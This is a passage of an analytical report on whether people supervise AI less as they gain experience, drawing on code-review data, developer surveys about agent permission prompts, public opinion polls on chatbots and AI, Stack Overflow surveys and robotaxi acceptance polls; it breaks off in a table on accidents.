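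The researchers fitted a statistical model to each of 343 reviewers to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Approval rose with the number of reviews for 65% of them and with the date for 46%, which suggests that experience mattered more than any general change over those months. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a reviewer's count of reviews rises as the months pass, and half of the 400 reviewers had no more than 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

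Results for individual agents are also mixed. Approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3), but the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor could each be due to chance. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 points. These similar increases are evidence against one agent's improvement explaining the whole rise, but they would also occur if all three agents had improved.

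The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time is presumably waiting, which suggests a growing backlog. Overloaded reviewers might approve more even if they haven't become used to the automation. Yu and colleagues considered this explanation but found no significant link between waiting time and approval.

The study gives good evidence that individual reviewers approve more agent-written code as they gain experience, but it does not establish that they have become complacent. Researchers could learn more by adding known faults to pull requests, or by comparing how many bugs turn up in code a reviewer approved early on and in code they approved later. They could also hide whether an agent or a person wrote the code, which would help show whether reviewers treat agents differently.

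### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Many developers who carefully review the code an agent writes still click through its permission prompts. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that was not statistically significant.

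The survey asked about seven kinds of action, so "at least one kind" includes developers who often approved only internet access without close review as well as those who did so for everything. For individual kinds, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers were somewhat more careful where the danger was more obvious.

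Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent has changed, were more careful about several kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Permission prompts may be weak largely because they include so little information about the consequences of approving.

Developers who let agents work more independently also approved actions without close review more often, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. This is evidence against the idea that experienced users simply replace approval with other kinds of supervision. However, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% had stepped in over a risky or destructive command.

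Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents more varied or riskier work may both see more problems and face more prompts, which is a more plausible explanation than awareness causing carelessness. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did.

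When the developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation and differences between activities for only 2%. An average over users therefore depends partly on who joins and who leaves, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing new and experienced users.

The survey cannot measure drift because each person took it only once. It also relied on people's own accounts of how carefully they checked. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific and rejected almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered suspiciously fast, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. But people who admit to approving without looking are probably telling the truth, so if anything the figures are likely too low.

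When the developers were asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of their answers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. All three reduce the damage from an unnoticed mistake, which makes it more reasonable to check less. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

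### Other companies and other kinds of work

Few other figures show how supervision changes with experience. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research blog of the software analytics company Jellyfish, examined records of Claude Code use at other companies. It counted supervision as low when a person was active for no more than 30% of a turn, which was the case in 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest 0.1%.

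This is partly due to the definition. The longest turns last more than an hour and a half, so a user would have to be active for almost half an hour to count as supervising one of them. Some of these turns were also mostly waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

The Jellyfish data qualify Anthropic's argument that the smooth growth of its longest turns suggests causes besides better models. At the companies in Jellyfish's data, the longest turns held steady at 70 to 100 minutes under Opus 4.6. Under its successor, Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Users may test each new model's limits and then return to shorter turns. If so, much of the change follows model releases rather than a steady growth in trust.

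Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft and found that those with more AI experience were willing to accept more autonomy, according to a summary by Wu and colleagues. The survey measured acceptance rather than actual oversight, and it compared different people at one time. People who like AI also tend to use it more, so causation could run in either direction.

There is much less evidence from outside software. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers, which other companies use to build their own agents. No other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic cannot tell how experienced the users of those agents are, but it can compare tasks by complexity. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.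 Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

The fall from 87% to 67% may have nothing to do with trust, since complex tasks have more steps and approving every step takes longer. But it means oversight could decline as people give agents more complex work, even if their attitudes don't change.

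Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, because checking an agent's work there may take as much expertise as doing it. Programmers can run the code and see whether it works. But people are also tempted to skip checks that take a lot of effort, and where errors take months to surface, users have few bad experiences to make them more cautious. A lawyer who finds that checking a summary takes as long as writing it might stop using the agent or stop checking its work. Only usage records from those fields can show which is more common.

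### AI research led by AI

AI companies are also delegating more of their own research to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by the company's own models. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

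This is a very fast change in reliance, but it is weak evidence of how quickly people relax, because the company's researchers gained both six months of experience and better models between February and August. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI's help. Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

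A team could also let AI lead more of its work and still examine every result. The 26% figure describes who directs the research, and a separate measurement covers how Anthropic oversees its agents' actions. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action in advance, more than a billion in total, and blocked about one in 47,000.

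People could not have done that screening, because a billion decisions at ten seconds each would keep about 17,000 full-time reviewers busy for the month. About 11 people could examine all of the roughly 21,000 blocked actions in the same time, at five minutes each, but they would never see a harmful action that the software had let through.

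## Chatbots: use has grown while stated opinion of AI has worsened

Chatbot users seldom have to approve anything, and outsiders cannot see which answers users check. Most evidence spanning several years therefore comes from surveys, which measure acceptance and the number of users better than they measure oversight.

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organization, has asked adults six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them "more concerned than excited", "more excited than concerned" or equally both. It has also counted ChatGPT users since 2023, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports those figures.

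| Opinion survey | Use ChatGPT (same year) | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | – | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | – | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 18% | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 23% | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 34% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 44% | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Use and concern both rose, but mostly at different times. Nearly all the increase in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by then. Their experience could explain the whole 14-point jump only if more than three-quarters of them had become newly concerned, so most of the jump was probably a reaction to news. Over the next three years, use more than doubled while concern stayed within two points, about what sampling error alone would produce.

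The wording of both questions changed slightly. In 2021, the opinion question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Until 2025, the use question was "Have you ever used ChatGPT?", and only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered it. In 2026, the question covered other chatbots too. Use of any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, with a similar change of wording. The wording alone is unlikely to explain changes this large. About a quarter of adults now use a chatbot every day.

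The opinion question also misses changes in how worried people are, since someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is very worried now gives the same answer both times. More specific fears have kept growing. The share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a larger rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

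Opinion of AI has worsened most among young adults. The share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 25% to 11%, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Yet younger people use chatbots the most. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. If familiarity reliably made people comfortable, opinion should have worsened less among younger adults than among older ones.

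### Other surveys, other countries

Gallup (2026), another American polling company, worked with Bentley University to ask whether AI does more harm than good. The share who said it does was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose ten points to 31% between 2023 and 2025, according to Bentley-Gallup's *Business in Society Survey* (2025), and then fell again. Extending the 2023–2025 trend would have wrongly predicted greater acceptance in 2026. Answers to Pew Research Center's question barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but in both polls the 2026 results were almost the same as in 2023.

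Trends in opinion are more mixed outside the United States. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), based on the polling company Ipsos' yearly survey of about 30 countries, reports that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which it attributes to ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI data, reports that in many of 30 countries, a larger share of people in 2025 than in 2022 thought the benefits of AI products outweigh the drawbacks.

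In the next survey, however, people in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both 2025 and 2026 had become less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI (Ipsos, 2026). In Britain, the share who felt excited about AI products fell eight percentage points in a year to 29%, while 62% felt nervous (Ipsos, *The British reserve*). Across 32 countries, 51% felt excited and 50% felt nervous, and many people felt both.

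Use has grown in most places pollsters have studied. In a survey commissioned by Google, Ipsos (2026) found that 66% of people across 21 countries had used an AI tool in the past year. That was 18 points more than in 2024 and 28 points more than in 2023, when the survey covered only 17 countries.

India and Nigeria rank highest on both trust in AI and deliberate use of it at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are low on both, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). Use may build trust, but the pattern could also arise if people who already trusted AI adopted it faster, or if younger and faster-growing countries were keener on new technology in general. But in the United States, where surveys have tracked both use and opinion, use grew for three years without any improvement in overall opinion.

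### How much depends on the question

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by the research site Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys because surveys word their questions differently. All five recruited people at random. The table shows three of them, from Pew Research Center, Gallup and Quinnipiac University Poll, in that order.

| Question (2026) | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | Negative answers per positive one |
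|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% | not offered | 34% | 1.6 |

In all five surveys, more Americans were negative than positive, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the question offers a middle answer. The second and third questions are fairly similar, but only one had that option. Without it, the positive share was 25 points higher and the negative share 16 points higher, which suggests that people who choose the middle lean slightly toward optimism. The comparison is rough because the second question was about society and the third was about people's own lives. Still, the 9% figure for "more excited" greatly understates how many Americans see something good in AI.

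Asking a different question can even reverse the trend. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, found that the share of the public who expect AI to be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58% in the fall of 2025 to 70% in April 2026. Gottfried and colleagues asked in February 2026 about the next 20 years and let people answer "equally positive and negative". Only 16% expected a positive effect on society, and 40% expected a negative one. Americans may well expect near-term benefits and long-term harm, but with results this far apart, anyone tracking acceptance should compare answers only to the same question over time.

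Even answers to the same question can change within weeks. In September 2026, 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). In the first days of October, the figures were 46% and 45%, so net favorability rose 10 points, from −9 to +1. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a typical size, chance alone could produce a change of about 8 points, so part of the rise was probably real.

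Net favorability among Republicans fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September, then rose to +15 in October. The drop looks temporary. Several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown in September, and President Trump then held a summit with technology companies at which he argued that they should regulate themselves. The timing of these events fits the fall and recovery, although 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the executive order Trump signed at the summit. A forecaster with only the September and October polls would think acceptance was growing by ten points a month, when it had mostly returned to its earlier level.

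### Why people use what worries them

The simplest explanation is that a tool can be useful to someone who does not trust it, as with the daily chatbot users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only the 49% who use chatbots could give either answer, so about six in ten users find that chatbots make them more productive. Most users reported no effect on their happiness or relationships. People use chatbots mostly for practical reasons, and they can benefit from them even while worrying a good deal about AI's effect on society.

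AI's users and its worriers are partly different people, but the two groups overlap too much for this to be a sufficient explanation. In Navigator Research's October poll, 56% of Americans used AI weekly, up seven points since December, but only 35% of those with an unfavorable view used it. That 35% presumably also refers to weekly use, since only 22% of all Americans never use AI. If so, people with an unfavorable view make up 28% of weekly users (0.45 × 0.35 ÷ 0.56).

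If using chatbots made people less concerned about AI, average opinion should have improved as chatbots spread. Suppose that 40% of users and 60% of non-users were more concerned than excited, and that new users adopted the outlook of existing users. Overall concern would have fallen from 56% to 51% as use rose from 18% to 44%, but it did not fall. Either new users kept their concerns, or something else, such as bad news, offset the effect of using chatbots. In the first case, users are more favorable than non-users only because favorable people adopted chatbots sooner.

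Pew Research Center could separate these possibilities by tracking the same people over time. It draws the respondents for these surveys from a standing group, the American Trends Panel, and many members take part in several surveys. Its researchers could compare the change in concern among people who started using chatbots between two surveys with the change among people who did not. The published tables give only net change, which can hide large changes in individuals, as it did among the programming students described earlier.

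People also judge the industry separately from its products. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. That share was the same in 2024, although chatbot use had grown by about half in between.

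Politics can shift these judgments without any change in the technology. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, and the share rose by 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, while falling by nine among Republicans, to 61%. These changes are weak evidence about people's experience with AI.

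News reaches people whether or not they use chatbots. It is the most convincing explanation for the jump in 2023, when few people had tried one, and for swings like those in September and October. In Navigator Research's October poll, 83% of Americans were hearing news about AI. Usefulness more easily explains why use kept growing. The two explanations are compatible, because people can find a chatbot useful even when news about AI worries them.

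### Developers: a smaller fall in trust than the headlines suggest

Software developers should be a good test because they use AI heavily and can often see whether its answers work. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys developers every year. The figures below come from its *Hype or not?* (2023) and later surveys.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
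| Use AI tools in development | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Favorable toward using them | 77% | 72% | 60% |
| Trust the accuracy of their output | 42% | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | – | 31% | 46% |

Taken at face value, trust fell by ten points in 2025 while use rose by 17. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) discusses these results and suggests that the novelty of AI was wearing off and people were judging it more pragmatically as they met inaccurate or confusing answers.

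However, different groups seem to have answered the trust question in the two years. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 60,907 people answered the question about use, but only 37,302 answered the one about trust, close to the number who used AI tools. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, so nearly everyone answered the trust question, including the 21.5% who did not use AI tools.

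As a rough correction, if none of the non-users trusted the tools, then 42% of users did (32.7 ÷ 78.5), one point less than in 2024. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) adds that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in 2025. If non-users trusted AI no more than people who used it monthly or less, these figures imply that between 38% and 42% of all users trusted it. Trust among users would then have fallen by between one and five points, rather than ten.

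The favorability figures have the same problem. In 2024, the number of people who answered that question matches the number who used AI tools or planned to, while in 2025 almost everyone answered it. If none of the 2025 respondents who neither used the tools nor planned to were favorable, then 71% of the rest were, compared with 72% in 2024. Nearly all of the apparent 12-point drop could therefore come from including people who didn't plan to use the tools.

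The rise in distrust is harder to explain away. Even if every non-user distrusted the tools in 2025, about 31% of users must have distrusted them too, the same share as in 2024. Some non-users were surely neutral, so distrust among users probably rose. More developers were therefore using tools whose accuracy they doubted, but trust fell much less than the published totals imply.

The people who take the survey have also changed. They are volunteers whom Stack Overflow reaches mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). More than 90,000 people took part in 2023 and about 31,000 in 2026. Over those years, many developers began asking chatbots simple questions instead of using the site. If the most satisfied AI users were the first to stop visiting, average trust among respondents would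 fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

The decline did not continue in the latest results. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62% of respondents were favorable toward using AI tools. The share who were very favorable rose from 23% to 32% in a year, while about a fifth remained unfavorable. Among daily users, 71% viewed AI positively, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

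Stack Overflow also announced that 87% now had some trust in AI's output, up from 31%, but the two figures are not comparable because the answer options had completely changed. People rated how much they trusted or distrusted the output's accuracy in 2025, but chose the circumstances in which they trusted the output in 2026. The 87% includes people who trust it "for low-risk work tasks only". The most common answer, at 48%, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important work decisions.

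### Whether chatbot users check less as they gain experience

People who trust AI because they can verify its answers are protected only if they do verify them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In February 2026, Stack Overflow surveyed almost 900 of its users about learning, with questions designed in partnership with OpenAI. Only 1% relied on AI alone, while 58% used both AI and technical documentation. Stack Overflow describes the other sources as a validation step, but people who use both may still accept a chatbot's answers without checking them. Stack Overflow also benefits commercially if people believe that AI answers need checking against human ones.

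People may be comparing sources less than they used to. The share of developers who learned from eight or more kinds of resource fell from about 49% in 2024 to 9% in 2025 and 7% in early 2026. However, people who did not use AI also cut back, and Stack Overflow had to adjust the categories to compare the years. In the 2026 survey, 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the source of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before. People may be checking less, or they may be checking somewhere else.

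Length of use may affect chatbot users differently from coding agent users. People with older accounts on Anthropic's chatbot handed over less of their tasks than people with newer ones, unlike experienced users of the company's coding agent. This could be because chatbot users have no permission prompts to get tired of. But comparing older accounts with newer ones has the selection problem described earlier, and people who hand over less of a task don't necessarily check the answer more carefully.

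Many people now also get AI answers without opening a chatbot. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% are not sure whether they do. People who do not know that a text came from an AI system can hardly adjust how carefully they check it.

Chatbot companies could directly measure how often users check answers. Many chatbots link to their sources, so a company could follow everyone who joined in a given month and compare how often they opened those links in their first week and in their fiftieth. Users might click less because the answers had improved, so the company could count only answers that later turned out to be wrong. Users who didn't click might have searched elsewhere or already known the answer, but a steep decline in clicks on wrong answers would be strong evidence of growing complacency.

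### Attitudes to robots before chatbots

Europeans were becoming less positive about automation well before ChatGPT. In European Union surveys, 70% of people had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in 2014. In 2017, when the question was widened to "robots and artificial intelligence", the share was 61%. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019), Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel analyzed data from these surveys on about 80,000 people in 27 countries and found that attitudes had worsened, especially toward robots at work.

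Few Europeans had used a robot, so the decline is unlikely to reflect disappointing experience. More likely, people had stopped seeing robots as a distant idea and begun to see them as a possible threat to their jobs. The change in wording weakens the last comparison, but the fall from 2012 to 2014 came before that change. These surveys make it less plausible that opinion of AI worsened because of a particular fault in chatbots, and they are a reason not to assume that people like automation more as it becomes more common.

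### Public support for oversight

Large majorities of Americans say they want AI companies to be supervised. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 survey, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who called it very important. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

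A single survey cannot show whether that support is weakening. Support is so high, though, that it could have fallen far only if it had once been almost unanimous. The poll also followed weeks of news about AI agents getting out of control, which may have raised the figures temporarily.

Repeated questions on related subjects do not show people becoming more relaxed. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has fallen slightly, and confidence in companies has not changed. In Ipsos's survey for Google, 58% preferred to foster scientific advances through AI, while 41% preferred to protect industries through regulation. Ipsos describes that preference as consistent with earlier years. Because the question presented regulation as a way to protect industries, not as a safety measure, the result does not contradict Americans' support for safety standards. It does suggest that several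 years of growing use have not changed how people weigh innovation against regulation.

Support for rules on companies also does not reliably predict how people supervise AI themselves. Someone can favor independent safety tests and still paste a chatbot's answer into an email unread. Similarly, developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of security problems were no more careful than others about approving an agent's actions. People may even check less because they assume a regulator or the company has already checked. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people each year what rules they want and how they handled the last AI answer they used.

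## Self-driving cars: local familiarity, national opinion and accidents

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, have spread city by city, whereas chatbots became available almost everywhere at once. Pollsters can therefore compare people who see driverless cars every day with people who have never seen one. A robotaxi passenger has nothing to supervise, so these polls measure acceptance rather than oversight.

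### National opinion

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has polled US drivers since 2016 on whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The last column of the table leaves out drivers who were unsure.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Would trust it | Unsure | Afraid, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| Late 2017 | 63% | – | – | – |
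| Spring 2018 | 73% | – | – | – |
| Early 2019 | over 70% | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 54% | 14% | 32% | 79% |
| 2022 | 55% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 68% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 88% |
| 2025 | about 60% | 13% | about 27% | 82% |

AAA's own releases are less exact than some press reports about how many people fear riding in self-driving cars. For early 2017, Gajanan (2017) reported 78% in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, but the AAA text in Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars* rounds this to three-quarters. For 2025, AAA's release (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*) gives six in ten.

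Fear of self-driving cars appears to have fallen by 24 points between early 2017 and 2021, but trust fell too. In early 2017, 19% of drivers would have trusted the car and only 4% were unsure, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). By 2021, trust was down to 14%, Kelley Blue Book reports, which leaves about a third of drivers unsure. AAA probably changed the answer options or made "unsure" easier to choose. Among drivers who were not unsure, four in five were afraid in both years, so the long decline in fear may not have happened.

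The rise in fear after 2022 is harder to explain away. Many drivers were unsure in both 2021 and 2024, but the share of the rest who were afraid rose from 79% to 88%.

Surveys with more consistent questions show no growth in acceptance of self-driving cars up to 2025. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars, but more trusting of partial automation and more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. In Gallup polls reported in James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, 19% of Americans said they would own or lease a driverless car in 2018, and the same share said so in October 2025. The share who thought roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% to 13%, even though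 more people expected such cars to be common within five years.

People can also learn about the technology without becoming more confident in it. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the share of vehicle owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026. The company's confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100.

The first sign that national opinion was softening came in 2026. The polling company YouGov has asked three times whether people would support or oppose driverless taxis in their own city or town. In March 2025, 25% were in favor and 56% were against (*Driverless Cars*, 2025). The results were almost the same in September 2025 (24% and 58%). By May 2026, support had risen to 31% and opposition had fallen to 51% (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the rise in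 support is probably real but could be small.

### San Francisco

Support rose much faster in San Francisco, where robotaxis are a daily sight. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports two polls of the city's voters on whether to allow "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles" to carry passengers there.

| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| All support | 44% | 67% |
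| All oppose | 51% | 29% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Support grew by 23 points in 22 months, or about one point a month. The log-odds of support rose by 0.95, or roughly 0.5 a year.

GrowSF, a political group that campaigns for self-driving cars, might not have publicized an unfavorable poll. But its question was balanced, and a newspaper's poll had similar results. In 2026 the *San Francisco Chronicle* asked 1,077 registered voters for their view of self-driving cars. 42% considered them a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to the *Chronicle*'s article in Mass Transit. The *Chronicle* asked about the cars in general and offered a middle answer, whereas GrowSF asked whether to allow them. Among people who took a side, 70% were positive in both polls. Opinion in the city may therefore have leveled off after July 2025, though comparing answers to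 two different questions is a poor way to judge a trend.

Part of the later rise in support may also have been a return to normal, because support may have been unusually low in September 2023. The month before, California regulators had let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides all over the city at any hour. Residents were arguing about cars that blocked emergency vehicles, and some opponents disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

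San Franciscans were also more favorable than other Americans to begin with. Among voters who took a side in September 2023, 46% supported the cars. Almost three years later, the comparable national share in YouGov's May 2026 poll was 38%. Years of earlier testing on the city's streets may explain the difference, or the city's demographics may.

### Whether exposure is the cause

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who have not. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Using a looser definition of comfort, they found that 72% of riders and 21% of everyone else were comfortable.

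However, comfort may lead people to ride, rather than riding making them comfortable. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 7% of adults had ridden and about 25% were comfortable riding alone. If riding had changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have had to be about eight times as likely as others to ride (20% against 2.6%). A difference that large is plausible, since people with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education, and those aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 64. Selection alone could therefore produce the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, though riding may still have an effect.

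In October 2025, 10% of Americans told Gallup they had ridden in a driverless car, but Pew Research Center found only 5% four months later. Some of those who said yes may have counted trips in cars that were only partially automated.

Comparing cities avoids the problem that people who choose to ride may already favor the cars, but companies choose where to operate. In a survey of more than 3,000 consumers, 52% of those in areas served by Waymo thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere (Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*). Parents in served areas were also more willing to let their children ride in one (30% against 12%). In Texas, 36% of people polled in Austin considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston (FOX 4, *Poll*, 2026). Waymo was operating in Austin in January 2026, before it served the other two cities. But Austin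 is also a center of the technology industry, so its residents might have been more favorable before the first robotaxi arrived.

Los Angeles is a counterexample because autonomous ride-hailing is available there but few people use it. A University of Southern California survey of 1,280 county residents in the spring of 2026 found that 5% had used it in the past year, while 28% had used Uber or Lyft with a driver. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered autonomous vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. But residents rated them safer than Uber or Lyft from harassment and crime (23% against 17%).

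The Los Angeles figures show that launching a service is not enough to make a whole county comfortable with it. They are weaker evidence about the effect of familiarity, because Waymo covers only part of the county and many residents rarely see its cars. Without an earlier survey that asked the same questions, they also don't show whether confidence is rising.

YouGov's regional figures come closer to a before-and-after comparison. Most robotaxi services are in the West, where the share of people who were very worried about driverless cars was 32% in March 2025, 34% in September and 22% in May 2026. In the Northeast, which had almost no service, the share went from 37% to 30% and then to 44%. We would expect this pattern if familiarity reduces worry, but each regional sample had fewer than 300 people, and the two regions moved apart by 26 points if measured from September but only 17 if measured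 from March.

Robotaxis are spreading to new places too slowly to explain the rise in national support by itself. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the share of Americans who believed driverless taxis were available in their own town rose from 12% to 19%. If people in such places are 18 points more favorable, as in the survey Kothari describes, that increase would add only 1.3 points to national support, which rose by seven points.

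San Francisco's change has at least two other possible causes. One is a better safety record. Waymo says its cars have 90% fewer crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars are safer than human drivers, which was the most common answer, and 9% mentioned convenience. If residents relaxed because the cars had proved safe, their trust was becoming better calibrated.

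But Americans elsewhere could read the same statistics, and few believed them. In May 2026, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. A good safety record may persuade people mainly when they can watch the cars themselves. If so, safety and familiarity increase trust together, and a survey cannot easily separate their effects.

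The other possible cause is the departure of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In September 2023, San Franciscans were judging two fleets, Cruise's and Waymo's. Cruise stopped operating the following month, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business. By July 2025, voters were mostly judging Waymo. A voter who had always disliked Cruise and liked Waymo could have moved from opposition to support without becoming any more used to driverless cars.

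Familiarity probably explains part of the difference between San Francisco and the country, but one point a month is best treated as an upper limit on its effect there. Waymo's planned expansion into 11 more cities in 2026 would allow a better test. Pollsters could survey the same residents before and after the cars arrive and compare them with residents of similar cities that still have no service.

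### More comfort does not mean less demand for oversight

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three-quarters of adults wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong, and the same share thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport, but they wanted manual control and community oversight just as much.

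Public support for regulation is also strong. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less. In the three Texas cities, at least 80% supported making companies report every collision to the government, though an advocacy group for stronger safety rules commissioned that poll. People who accept robotaxis do not necessarily want looser oversight norms, so acceptance alone is not enough to forecast how those norms will change.

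### How far accidents set opinion back

The table compares the last national poll before each of three well-known incidents with the first one after it.

| Incident | Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal Uber crash, March 2018 | Afraid to ride (AAA) | 63% (late 2017) | 73% (spring 2018) | +10 |
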